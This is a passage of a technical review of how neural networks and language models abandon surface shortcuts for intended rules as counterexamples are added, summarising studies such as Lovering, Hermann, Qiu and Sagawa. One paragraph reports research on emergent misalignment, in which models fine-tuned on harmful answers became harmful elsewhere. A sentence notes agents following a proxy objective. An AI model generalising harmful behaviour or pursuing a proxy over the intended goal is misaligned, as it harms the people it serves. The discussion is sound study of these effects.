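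This experiment supports the hypothesis only broadly, because it compares one easy feature with three very hard ones and has nothing in between. The figures for the hard features are also rough. Encoding 200,000 labels without learning anything would take 200,000 bits, yet two of the features took more than that. Lovering and colleagues traced this to the model overfitting the small early blocks and then making confident mistakes on the next ones. A second method of measuring the MDL ranked the features in the same order of difficulty but put "first number equals last number" at 607,460 bits, about 50% more than the first method did.

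### Grammatical rules in pretrained models

The second test covers the range between these extremes. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, on 20 datasets built around three English constructions:

- **Subject-verb agreement** (7 datasets). "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "wounds" is not.
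- **Negative polarity items** (4 datasets), which are words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, even though it contains a negation.
- **Filler-gap dependencies** (9 datasets). "I knew what he recognized yesterday" is grammatical because "what" fills the place of the missing object. "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday" is not.

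The surface features included sentence length, verb tense and the presence of particular words. Each dataset started with 2,000 ambiguous sentences, and the counterexample rates were the same as before. A rate of 0.1% means about two sentences here, compared with 200 sequences in the number task.

The measured description lengths show how much the competition between features can vary when the intended rule stays the same. The following ratios are for subject-verb agreement in sentences where other nouns stand between the subject and the verb:

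| Surface feature | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence begins with a particular word, such as "often" | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Sentence is longer | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Noun before the verb is singular | 0.88 | 0.39 | 1.27 |
| Verb agrees with the nearest noun | 1.84 | 1.44 | 1.31 |

Agreement with the subject takes between 173 and 192 bits to extract from BERT in all four datasets. The surface feature takes 12 bits when it is an opening word and 319 when it is agreement with the nearest noun. The hypothesis therefore predicts that BERT needs far more counterexamples to stop relying on the opening word than to stop relying on the nearest noun. The same reasoning could explain the title-case results in MSGS, since title case may have been much easier to extract than irregular verbs.

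Across the 20 datasets, the models behaved broadly as predicted. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the surface feature, they learned the intended rule even without counterexamples. When it was much harder, they needed a high counterexample rate. To summarize this, Lovering and colleagues averaged each model's test scores over all the rates and compared the averages with the MDL figures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two orderings match. They also compared the MDL ratio with the lowest rate at which a model's score was nearly perfect (above 0.99), a stricter criterion than the switch point:

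| Model | Ratio and average score | Intended feature's MDL and average score | Surface feature's MDL and average score | Ratio and lowest sufficient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 | −0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 | −0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 | −0.55 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 | −0.48 |

The last row is a baseline whose only pretraining is GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors. It learned the intended rule on only 11 of the 20 datasets, and for most of these it needed a counterexample rate of 50%. Its behavior varied so little that it left little for extractability to explain.

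For the four pretrained models, a higher ratio correlates with better average scores, but the ratio is not always the best predictor. For T5, the difficulty of the intended feature alone predicts the scores much better than the ratio does (correlations of −0.91 and 0.57), and for RoBERTa, the difficulty of the surface feature alone predicts them almost as well as the ratio. The ratio's correlation with the lowest sufficient rate is weaker for GPT-2 (−0.29) and not statistically significant.

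The language tests also left out sentences with the intended feature but not the surface one, so a model that required both features would have scored perfectly. Such sentences may be impossible to write for words such as "ever", because the grammatical context needs a trigger word that a model can memorize.

### Changing how available a feature is

Lovering and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation does not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggested training a model on parsing first, to make grammatical features easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

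Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested cause and effect more directly, although in image classifiers and small networks instead of language models. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Counterexamples lower the surface rule's predictivity. If 1% of the training data are counterexamples and the rest are ambiguous, the surface rule is right 99% of the time instead of always.

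In their main experiment, Hermann and colleagues built each input from two hidden quantities, each a noisy clue to the label. The intended clue was right 90% of the time, and the surface clue was usually less reliable. They made the surface clue more available by scaling up its contribution to the input, which did not change its reliability. They then compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier, which weights each clue according to its reliability.

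When both clues were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. This bias grew with the number of layers, and networks without nonlinear units showed little of it. Applying more nonlinear transformations to the intended clue made it harder to recover and also made networks rely more on the surface clue.

Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average value from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. In this idealized case, the network is more sensitive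 to the 85% feature once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification of the 90% feature.

The formula depends on several approximations. It also gives no switch point for mixed-rate experiments, because the intended rule is always right in them and its μ would be infinite.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and Hermann and colleagues varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, networks misclassified many more birds on mismatched backgrounds than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, masking parts of the background or removing the background's color made the networks rely more on the bird. Enlarging and masking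 also had this effect in a network pretrained on a large image collection.

Both accounts hold that a network may prefer a less reliable feature because it is easier to extract, and that this preference depends on how the two features compare. Lovering and colleagues measured the difference in extractability in existing models, while Hermann and colleagues created the difference and saw the networks' behavior change. The second result makes it more plausible that extractability also affects which feature a language model uses, but nobody appears to have run the parsing experiment that would test this.

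### Failing to switch or switching late

A network that still follows the surface rule at the end of training might have learned the intended rule with more time. Qiu, Kuang and Goel studied this in *Complexity Matters* (2024) using strings of +1s and −1s. In one version of the task, the surface feature was the product of a few entries and the intended feature was the product of more entries, which is much harder to learn. A fixed share of the strings were counterexamples, and the supply of new strings was unlimited.

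The network took longer to learn the intended rule when the surface feature was simpler or the counterexample rate was lower. Lowering the counterexample rate made little difference until it fell below a threshold, after which training time rose sharply. Even when only 1% of the strings were counterexamples, the network eventually learned the intended rule perfectly. When the dataset was limited, slower learning led to worse final performance.

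With unlimited data and time, a harder pair of rules may delay the switch without preventing it. In the number-sequence task, the network with the hardest feature failed, but this may be partly because it had only 200,000 sequences.

The training algorithm also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two standard algorithms, SGD and Adam, on the task that Qiu and colleagues designed. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple surface feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the intended feature. Extractability therefore depends on the features, the network and the training method together, so a measurement made with one algorithm may not hold for another.

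### Can anyone predict the switch point in advance?

The results so far do not let a developer use the extractability ratio to calculate how many counterexamples to collect. A rank correlation shows only that pairs with higher ratios tend to need fewer counterexamples. It would be the same whether the required rates ran from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%. The required rate for each pair is also only a rough estimate, because the seven rates tested in the experiment were far apart.

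The ratios also aren't comparable across models. In 13 of the 20 language datasets, the published description lengths give T5 a higher ratio than BERT, so T5 should usually have needed fewer counterexamples, but it generally needed more. Lovering and colleagues suspect this is because they gave T5 an added classification layer instead of letting it answer in text, as it had in pretraining. If so, a change in the fine-tuning setup can outweigh a difference in extractability.

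Measuring the ratio also requires data that a developer may not have. For the language tasks, Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature by training a model to distinguish surface-only counterexamples from sentences with both features. A developer with enough counterexamples to do this could simply add them to the training data. This method also makes the correlation less surprising, because a model that quickly learns to separate these two types of sentence should need few counterexamples in the mixed data.

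Measuring description lengths also doesn't obviously take less computation than running the whole mixed-rate experiment. With the standard block sizes, each description length takes ten training runs, so measuring both features takes 20, although most of these runs use a small fraction of the data. The mixed-rate experiment, with seven rates and three seeds, takes 21.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a forecast that takes less work because it needs no labeled features. The method trains a small model first and uses how its error falls on each example to separate easy examples from difficult ones before the larger model starts training. The difficult examples are those that the easy features do not explain, and they may include counterexamples. But the method does not identify the competing rules or estimate how many counterexamples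 a model would need to switch.

### Evidence from larger models

No published study seems to have compared description lengths with switch points in the large language models of 2025 or 2026. The closest results concern the preference for simple rules more generally. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested GPT-4 on two logical rules, one simpler than the other, by putting examples in the prompt instead of training on them. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 followed the simpler one on new cases where the rules disagreed. When the examples fitted only the complex rule, GPT-4 followed that one. The experiment did not test intermediate numbers of counterexamples.

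Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied language models fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area. Such models may begin to give harmful answers in unrelated areas too. The training data fit both a narrow rule (be harmful in this area) and a general one (be harmful everywhere). Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is measurably more stable and efficient. This agrees with the idea that a network favors the easier solution, although "easier" here does not mean fewer bits in a prequential code. Experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict that the harmful behavior would spread.

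## When counterexamples break the surface rule, what replaces it?

A network can stop following the surface rule without learning the intended one. This happened to some of the networks that Jha and colleagues trained on sequences of ten numbers, where the surface feature was the presence of a 2. The hardest intended feature they tested was the presence of two equal neighbors. In one setting, surface-only counterexamples were as common as sequences with both features, so a sequence with a 2 was equally likely to have either label. The 2 then had almost no influence on the networks' answers, but the equal neighbors had much less influence than they should have. Networks seemed to learn the intended rule only when their training data also included a very large number of intended-only counterexamples. With an easy intended feature (the presence of a 1), networks learned the intended rule even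 when sequences with both features outnumbered surface-only counterexamples by 10,000 to 1.

### What one kind of counterexample leaves open

A network that can detect both features may also combine them. This table shows which training examples each of four rules gets right:

| Output 1 if ... | Ambiguous examples | Surface-only counterexamples | Intended-only counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
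| the surface feature is present | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| both features are present | Right | Right | Wrong |
| either feature is present | Right | Wrong | Right |
| the intended feature is present | Right | Right | Right |

Either kind of counterexample contradicts the surface rule on its own. But it takes both kinds to contradict both of the mixed rules in the middle rows, no matter how many examples there are of one kind.

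A network trained on only one kind of counterexample may still learn the intended rule if its inductive bias favors that rule, as the "contains the number 1" network did with surface-only counterexamples. With harder features, there is a serious risk that the network will learn a mixed rule instead.

### A hundred mixtures of the two kinds

Jha and colleagues expected counterexamples to make networks unlearn the surface rule without necessarily adopting the intended one. To test this, they added counterexamples of each kind to 200,000 ambiguous sequences, using every combination of ten amounts (0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000). With four intended features and three seeds, the design called for 1,200 networks, but a few jobs failed, leaving 1,191.

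They then ran a regression for each of the four test accuracies, controlling for training set size and label balance. The coefficients below are in standardized units, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes. All are statistically significant except the coefficient of 0.03.

| Effect of adding more ... | Surface-only cases | Intended-only cases | Cases with both features | Cases with neither |
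|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-only counterexamples | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Intended-only counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

Surface-only counterexamples made the networks output 0 more often when a sequence contained a 2. An output of 0 is right for surface-only cases but wrong for cases with both features, where accuracy fell. Intended-only counterexamples made the networks output 1 more often when there was no 2, which raised accuracy on intended-only cases and lowered it on cases with neither feature. A network can make both changes without detecting the intended feature.

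The side effects depended on the intended feature. For the two features of intermediate difficulty, each kind of counterexample improved accuracy on both kinds of disagreement, but improved it roughly three to five times as much on its own kind. For the hardest feature, surface-only counterexamples did not help on intended-only cases, and intended-only counterexamples reduced accuracy on surface-only cases.

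### The two phases

A regression fits one straight line to the whole range of doses, so it can hide a change of direction. The curves for intended-only counterexamples change direction at the 1% level mentioned earlier (about 2,000 examples). Below that level, the networks only output 1 more often when there is no 2. Above it, all four accuracies rise together, which no rule based only on the 2 can produce.

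Jha and colleagues supported this reading with another comparison. Surface-only cases and cases with both features all contain a 2, so a network that relies only on the 2 must output 1 equally often for both. The same is true of intended-only cases and cases with neither feature, because none of them contains a 2. During the first phase, the gap in how often the networks output 1 stayed flat within each pair, which suggests that they were not relying more on the intended feature. In the second phase, the gaps grew toward their maximum.

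Surface-only counterexamples produced similar phases, but the results varied more and accuracy on intended-only cases rose much more slowly. For the two hardest features in this study (equal neighbors, and a first number that equals the last), accuracy on those cases never became high, although the networks eventually reached perfect accuracy on the other three combinations of the surface and intended features. A network that output 1 only when both features were present would produce the same pattern.

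These curves average over all amounts of the other kind of counterexample, but the full grid for the hardest feature shows how much that amount matters. With 0 or 10 intended-only counterexamples, no number of surface-only ones improved accuracy on intended-only cases. The reverse was also true. When intended-only counterexamples made up about 1% of the data, adding surface-only ones sometimes reduced accuracy. Jha and colleagues suspect that the networks then relied on features that work only in training, such as particular pairs of adjacent numbers. A network that memorized "37 37" as a sign of label 1, instead of learning to recognize equal neighbors in general, could not use that pair on the test sequences because they contained only new numbers.

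The second phase therefore requires some counterexamples of each kind, at least when the intended feature is hard to extract. This is a problem in practice because developers can usually generate only the surface-only kind easily. If developers also test only on surface-only cases, a network that requires both features will look like a complete success.

### Fixes that depend on the template

Developers often generate counterexamples from templates, so the counterexamples can share other properties. A network may learn one of these properties instead of the intended rule.

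In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) studied numerical reasoning by taking a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI and training it further on sentence pairs about quantities. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years must have lasted more than 2, but may not have lasted 8. The model began at 40% accuracy on this task, which has three possible answers. It did well after about 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000.

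Under Liu and colleagues' inoculation method, this would count as only a gap in the original data. But Rozen and colleagues then trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates. Accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. The model had probably memorized how particular numbers compare instead of learning to compare numbers in general.

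Results on their other task were more mixed. "Lend Italy some of their land" means the same as "lend some of their land to Italy", but "lend Italy" on its own means something else. The model at first answered yes to almost every pair of this kind. After 4,000 examples, it was right on about 90% of the pairs where the answer was no. It also did well on verbs that had not appeared in the new training examples. But a model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long, complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. A fix can therefore generalize well to new vocabulary but less well to more complex sentences, and a test that changes only the vocabulary will miss this.

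Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added counterexamples to the MNLI training data. The most effective ones swapped the subject and object of a sentence. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", even though the words are the same. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs, fine-tuned BERT with 15 seeds for each amount, and tested it on HANS.

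On the lexical overlap cases where the right answer is no, accuracy rose from 28% with no added pairs to 46%, 71% and 73%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed at 84%. Adding control pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help.

The results for individual constructions are more informative. The second column below, which is based on the sample sentences that Min and colleagues give, shows whether the shared words come in a different order in the second sentence:

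| Construction | Word order | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: no** | | | | | |
| Subject and object swapped | Changed | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | Changed | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | Changed | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | Changed | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | Same | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Subsequence cases (average) | Same | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
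| Constituent cases (average) | Same | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| **Right answer: yes** | | | | | |
| Passive | Changed | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| Prepositional phrase | Same | 100% | 98% | 85% | 86% |

Min and colleagues concluded that the swapped pairs led BERT to use grammatical knowledge it already had. Accuracy also rose on constructions that were not in the added pairs, such as relative clauses, which supports this conclusion. They acknowledged that the model still did badly on passives, and suggested that BERT may not represent passives well enough.

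A cruder rule, answering no whenever the shared words come in a different order, would explain much of the same pattern. It fits every swapped pair, and it would produce large gains on the four constructions where the order changes and small gains where it stays the same. The passives are the strongest evidence for it. With 1,215 added pairs, the model wrongly accepted 87% of inferences like the one from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers", which keep the order. It accepted only 67% of valid inferences like the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", which reverse the order.

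Word order cannot fully explain the change, though. Accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on one subsequence construction that keeps the word order ("The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not imply "The managers heard the secretary"). Accuracy also fell on some valid inferences that keep the order, including conjunctions, from 83% to 66%. Some of the change was probably a general tendency to answer no when the words overlap, much like the first phase in Jha and colleagues' networks.

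Another set of 405 pairs combined swapped sentences with active-passive pairs. Some of the active-passive pairs reverse the word order but keep the meaning, and others keep the order but change the meaning, so both kinds contradict the word-order rule. BERT trained on this set was right on 64% of the lexical overlap cases where the answer is no and 92% of those where it is yes, compared with 71% and 77% when trained on 405 swapped pairs alone. The average is slightly higher for the combined set (78%, compared with 74%). But active-passive pairs alone helped little. With 1,215 of them, accuracy on the invalid passive inferences was only 1%.

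To detect a template-bound fix, a tester needs new cases that preserve the intended distinction but change the other properties the counterexamples share, preferably one at a time. Sentence length is one such property to check, since Min and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, training on HANS examples improved accuracy on another word-overlap test only for sentences similar in length to those in HANS. The new cases should also include some where the surface rule gives the right answer, to check whether the network has merely reversed that rule.

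### Memorized exceptions

A large network can also keep the surface rule and memorize the counterexamples as exceptions. It then makes no errors on the training data but still follows the surface rule on new cases.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this depends on model size. An overparameterized model has enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example. One task was to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, where most blond people are women, so gender is a surface feature. Another used the bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. They also created a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, 10% of them counterexamples. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally.

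The table shows the error on new examples from the group where each model did worst:

| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

The best small models made some training errors, including a 12.4% error rate on the worst group in CelebA. The large models made no training errors, and their average error on new examples was lower. But they did worst on new examples from the smallest groups, such as blond men. Without the extra weight on rare groups, models of every size did badly on those groups.

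Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model must memorize. A model that follows the surface rule has to memorize the counterexamples, while one that follows the intended rule has to memorize every example in which the intended feature is too noisy to give the right answer. If training favors the solution that needs less memorization, the model can learn the surface rule.

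In the synthetic dataset, the surface feature is nearly noiseless, so following it leaves 300 counterexamples to memorize. The intended feature is noisy enough that even the best use of it would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480. The surface rule therefore needs less memorization. If half of the data were counterexamples, the surface rule would leave 1,500 examples to memorize, more than the intended rule would. When the experiment used that proportion, large models did better than small ones on the worst group.

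Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. Each input includes the two features and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so the model can memorize one example by putting weight on its noise without affecting its answers on others. More memorization means larger weights, and training favors the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum, ‖w‖². For a model that uses only the surface feature, the smallest possible sum satisfies:

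‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_counter / σ²

For a model that uses only the intended feature:

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n / σ²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *n*_counter is the number of counterexamples, σ² is the size of the noise vectors, and the γs are constants. The surface rule needs larger weights as the number of counterexamples grows, while the intended rule needs larger weights as the whole dataset grows. The proof covers a case where at most 1 example in 2,001 is a counterexample and the surface feature is much less noisy than the intended one. In that case, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of new cases wrong in its worst group, while a model without the noise inputs can get fewer than a quarter wrong.

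This argument does not carry over directly to most mixed-rate experiments, where the intended rule is right on every example. A network that can extract the intended feature then has nothing to memorize, so a preference for less memorization would favor the intended rule. The network could still learn the surface rule if the intended feature is hard to extract, but Sagawa and colleagues' model does not cover that case because both of its features are equally easy to learn.

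Giving the counterexamples extra weight did not solve the problem for the large models. In the linear case, once a model fits all the data, the weighting has no effect on the final solution. Discarding most of the common examples worked better. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data, with equal numbers from each group. A large model trained on this subset had a 15.1% error rate on its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data.

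Memorized exceptions are easy to detect by comparison, because the network is much more accurate on the training counterexamples than on new ones of exactly the same kind. This comparison doesn't detect a template-bound fix, which also works on new examples from the same template. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't replace the comparison. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a regression model faces a trade-off between test error and reliance on the surface feature, so relying on that feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

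Pretrained language models learn something from counterexamples that applies to new sentences. The MNLI counterexamples that Tu and colleagues studied improved accuracy on HANS, whose sentences are different, so the models can't have simply memorized the counterexamples.

### Similarity to past examples

A network may also generalize from counterexamples by overall similarity. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) takes this idea from cognitive psychology. A rule-based learner uses as few features as it needs to separate the categories, whereas an exemplar-based learner compares a new case with past examples on all their features, including irrelevant ones.

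One of their tests used film reviews. The intended feature was whether the review was positive or negative, and the surface feature was whether it contained the word "film". They trained small recurrent networks on three selections of reviews and tested them on a combination that none of the selections included. In the table, A and B stand for the two sentiments:

| Condition | Reviews in training | Accuracy on B with "film" |
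|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | A with "film", B without | 19.7% |
| Partial exposure | A with "film", A without, B without | 30.1% |
| Zero-shot | A without "film", B without | 84% |

The cue conflict condition contains only ambiguous reviews. In partial exposure, a quarter of the training data are A reviews without "film", which serve as counterexamples. They show that a review without the word can belong to either category, but they raised accuracy by only about 10 percentage points. The networks did much better when they had never seen the word.

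A rule-based learner would do equally well in the last two conditions, because the same sentiment rule fits both. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore use the difference in performance between the two, here 54 points, as a measure of exemplar-based generalization. They checked the measure on models whose behavior they already knew. It was zero for a linear classifier, which can only learn a simple boundary, and high for a Gaussian process, which generalizes from nearby examples. Neural networks scored between the two.

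The film result also fits one of the mixed rules described earlier. In partial exposure, every review with "film" belongs to A, so the rule "choose A if the review has sentiment A or contains 'film'" makes no training errors. The test shows that the network still uses the surface feature, but not whether it does so through similarity or a mixed rule.

Image networks behaved similarly on CelebA. When the task was to recognize men and the training data contained no blond men, a network classified 60% of blond men correctly. When Dasgupta and colleagues also removed the blond women, this rose to 75%. Blond women fit the intended rule, but without blond men in the data, they make blond hair look like a sign of being a woman.

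The drop disappeared when Dasgupta and colleagues used another CelebA training set that contained both kinds of counterexample. The surface feature and the label were as strongly correlated as in partial exposure, and there were slightly fewer counterexamples (about 21% of the data instead of 25%), but accuracy was close to the zero-shot level. This is partly because the training data now included the combination used in the test. Still, the result means that neither the strength of a correlation nor the total counterexample rate determines which rule a network will follow.

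### Following the intended rule only on familiar structures

The last possibility is a conditional rule. The network follows the intended rule on inputs that resemble the training examples supporting it, but does something else on other inputs.

Qin and colleagues found this in their question-formation experiments. The training data contained 50,000 ambiguous questions and 50,000 sentences for the network to copy. The copied sentences had a clause between the subject and the main verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." They encouraged the network to learn the hierarchical rule, although they were not counterexamples, since the network did not have to turn them into questions. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied sentences constant and varied how many different grammatical structures they had.

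When all 50,000 copied sentences had the same structure, the networks followed the hierarchical rule on questions with that structure or a similar one. On very different structures, accuracy was about 25%, the same as random answers would give. Qin and colleagues measured similarity by tree-edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. Accuracy fell as this distance grew.

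With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy on questions where the rules disagree swung up and down during training. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule for all structures. The number of copied sentences was the same in every case, so the difference came from their variety.

The networks trained on a single structure were also stable during training and perfect on ambiguous questions, so neither result is evidence that a network has learned a general rule. A better test is to plot accuracy on new cases against their distance from the training examples. The line should be flat if the network has switched to the general rule and slope downward if it follows a conditional rule. The test cases need to extend well beyond the structures in the training data, or the slope won't be visible.

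A conditional rule can be hard to distinguish from a template-bound fix, because both fail on unfamiliar inputs. They differ on familiar inputs, where a network with a conditional rule uses the intended feature and so should still be right when the tester changes the vocabulary or breaks an accidental pattern. The number-comparison model of Rozen and colleagues failed such a test, since changing only the numbers lowered its accuracy even in familiar sentences.

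Qin and colleagues also observed that networks stopped following one rule before settling on another. With the original training data for question formation, every run first reached 0% accuracy on the questions where the rules disagree, so it was consistently following the linear rule. Accuracy began to rise only after that. In many runs it swung as described earlier, so stopping an unstable run at an arbitrary point could give almost any score. The networks were small transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to larger models.

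The parenthesis classifiers that used a first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar strings suggest that conditional behavior is not limited to this task. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a general rule was more stable than a narrow one in large language models, which is some evidence against a preference for conditional rules in those models. But neither rule was a surface rule that counterexamples had contradicted.

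## Is it the number or the share of counterexamples that matters?

RoBERTa-base switched from the title-case rule to the irregular-verb rule when 10 of its 10,000 training sentences were counterexamples. If the number of counterexamples matters, ten would still be enough for a developer with a million or a billion training examples. If the share matters, it would take 1,000 counterexamples for a million examples and one million for a billion.

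Most mixed-rate experiments vary the number and the share of counterexamples together, so they can't show which one matters. Warstadt and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% always meant ten counterexamples. Jha and colleagues always started from 200,000 ambiguous sequences, and they acknowledge that the change at about 2,000 counterexamples might depend on the number, the 1% share or both. The inoculation experiments are no clearer, because the share depends on which training data are counted. Liu and colleagues' 100 challenge examples came to less than 0.03% of the original training data but made up all of the data in the second phase of training.

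### Two idealized learners

Two simple models of learning give opposite answers. Both are only illustrations, and neither is a realistic description of a neural network.

The first is a Bayesian learner, which starts with odds between the two rules and updates them with each example. Suppose that it considers only these two rules and knows that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random. Each example multiplies the odds in favor of the intended rule by this ratio:

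P(label | intended rule) / P(label | surface rule)

On an ambiguous example, both rules predict the same label, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is true of a thousand ambiguous examples or a billion. When the rules disagree, a label that follows the intended rule has a probability of 1 − ε under that rule and ε under the surface rule. A fraction ε of these labels are wrong and count in favor of the surface rule instead. The average evidence from each case of disagreement, in bits, is therefore:

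(1 − 2ε) × log₂[(1 − ε) / ε]

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1 (about a million to one) in favor of the surface rule. The learner then needs 20 bits of evidence to make the rules equally likely. With 1% label noise, each counterexample provides about 6.5 bits on average, so about 4 are enough. With 30% noise, each provides about 0.49 bits, so about 41 are needed. The number needed depends on the prior odds and the noise but not on the size of the training set.

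If the learner has to estimate the noise rate from the data, having more ambiguous examples makes each counterexample stronger evidence for the intended rule, because after many clean labels, labeling mistakes are a less plausible explanation for the counterexamples. Suppose the learner starts out treating every noise rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and all the labels follow the intended rule. Overcoming the same prior odds then takes four counterexamples if there are 100 ambiguous examples, but only two if there are 10,000.

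The second learner tries the simplest rule first and stops if its average error is no higher than some tolerance. The surface rule's average error is the counterexample rate. With a tolerance of 0.5% and a million training examples, the learner accepts the surface rule unless there are more than 5,000 counterexamples. A reinforcement learning agent that only approximately maximizes its reward is similar, because it loses little reward by following a proxy objective if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended objective are rare.

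This is how the number of counterexamples scales for the two learners:

| Training examples | Bayesian, 1% noise | Bayesian, 30% noise | 0.5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 4 | About 41 | More than 50 |
| 1 million | About 4 | About 41 | More than 5,000 |
| 1 billion | About 4 | About 41 | More than 5 million |

Neither model fits the language experiments well. A learner with a 0.5% tolerance would have kept the title-case rule when ten of 10,000 examples contradicted it, but RoBERTa-base gave it up. A Bayesian learner gains no evidence from seeing the same example again, but in Tu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass through the same data.

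### How much influence rare examples have in gradient training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss (a measure of error). If *c* is the counterexample rate, the average loss is:

(1 − *c*) × (mean loss on ambiguous examples) + *c* × (mean loss on counterexamples)

The share of counterexamples may not be decisive, because examples do not all affect the weights equally. With the usual loss for classification, an example has more influence the more wrong the network is about it. If 1% of the data are counterexamples, a network that uses only the surface feature has the lowest average loss when it gives the surface rule's answer a probability of 99%. Each counterexample then has 99 times as much influence as each ambiguous example, so the two groups have equal influence in total.

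Qiu and colleagues worked out what this means for the intended feature in the version of their +1 and −1 task where each feature is a product of several entries. At the start of training, the gradient toward a feature shrinks exponentially with the number of entries in the product, so the network learns a much simpler surface feature first. Once part of the network has learned it and reached the best level of confidence, the gradient toward the intended feature is weaker than it would be if the surface feature did not predict the label. The remaining fraction is:

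4*c*(1 − *c*)

The next table shows this fraction for several rates. The last two columns are an extrapolation, which assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient:

| Counterexample rate | Remaining gradient | Training time | Counterexamples processed, relative to the 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1× | 1.00 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.6× | 0.63 |
| 10% | 36% | 2.8× | 0.56 |
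| 5% | 19% | 5.3× | 0.53 |
| 1% | 4% | 25× | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 250× | 0.50 |

When counterexamples are rare, halving their share of the training data doubles the time the network takes to learn the intended rule, but it processes about the same number of counterexamples before it does. So if the number of training steps is fixed, the share determines whether the network switches in time. If training can continue indefinitely and new examples never run out, the number of counterexamples processed better predicts when the network switches.

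Qiu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network until its answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the intended feature. Training time rose sharply when the counterexample rate fell below about 20%. The formula alone would produce much of this pattern, since it gives a slowdown of only 1.6-fold at 20% but 25-fold at 1%. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes. The surface feature has a stronger gradient than the intended one at the start of training only if it predicts the label well enough, and it is harder to unlearn when counterexamples are rare.

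In Qiu and colleagues' networks, the units that had learned the surface feature mostly kept it, while others gradually learned the intended feature. The researchers note that a small network might not have enough units left to learn the intended feature. When counterexamples were rare, the surface feature remained easy to read out of the network even after the network had learned the intended rule, but it faded when counterexamples made up about 40% of the data.

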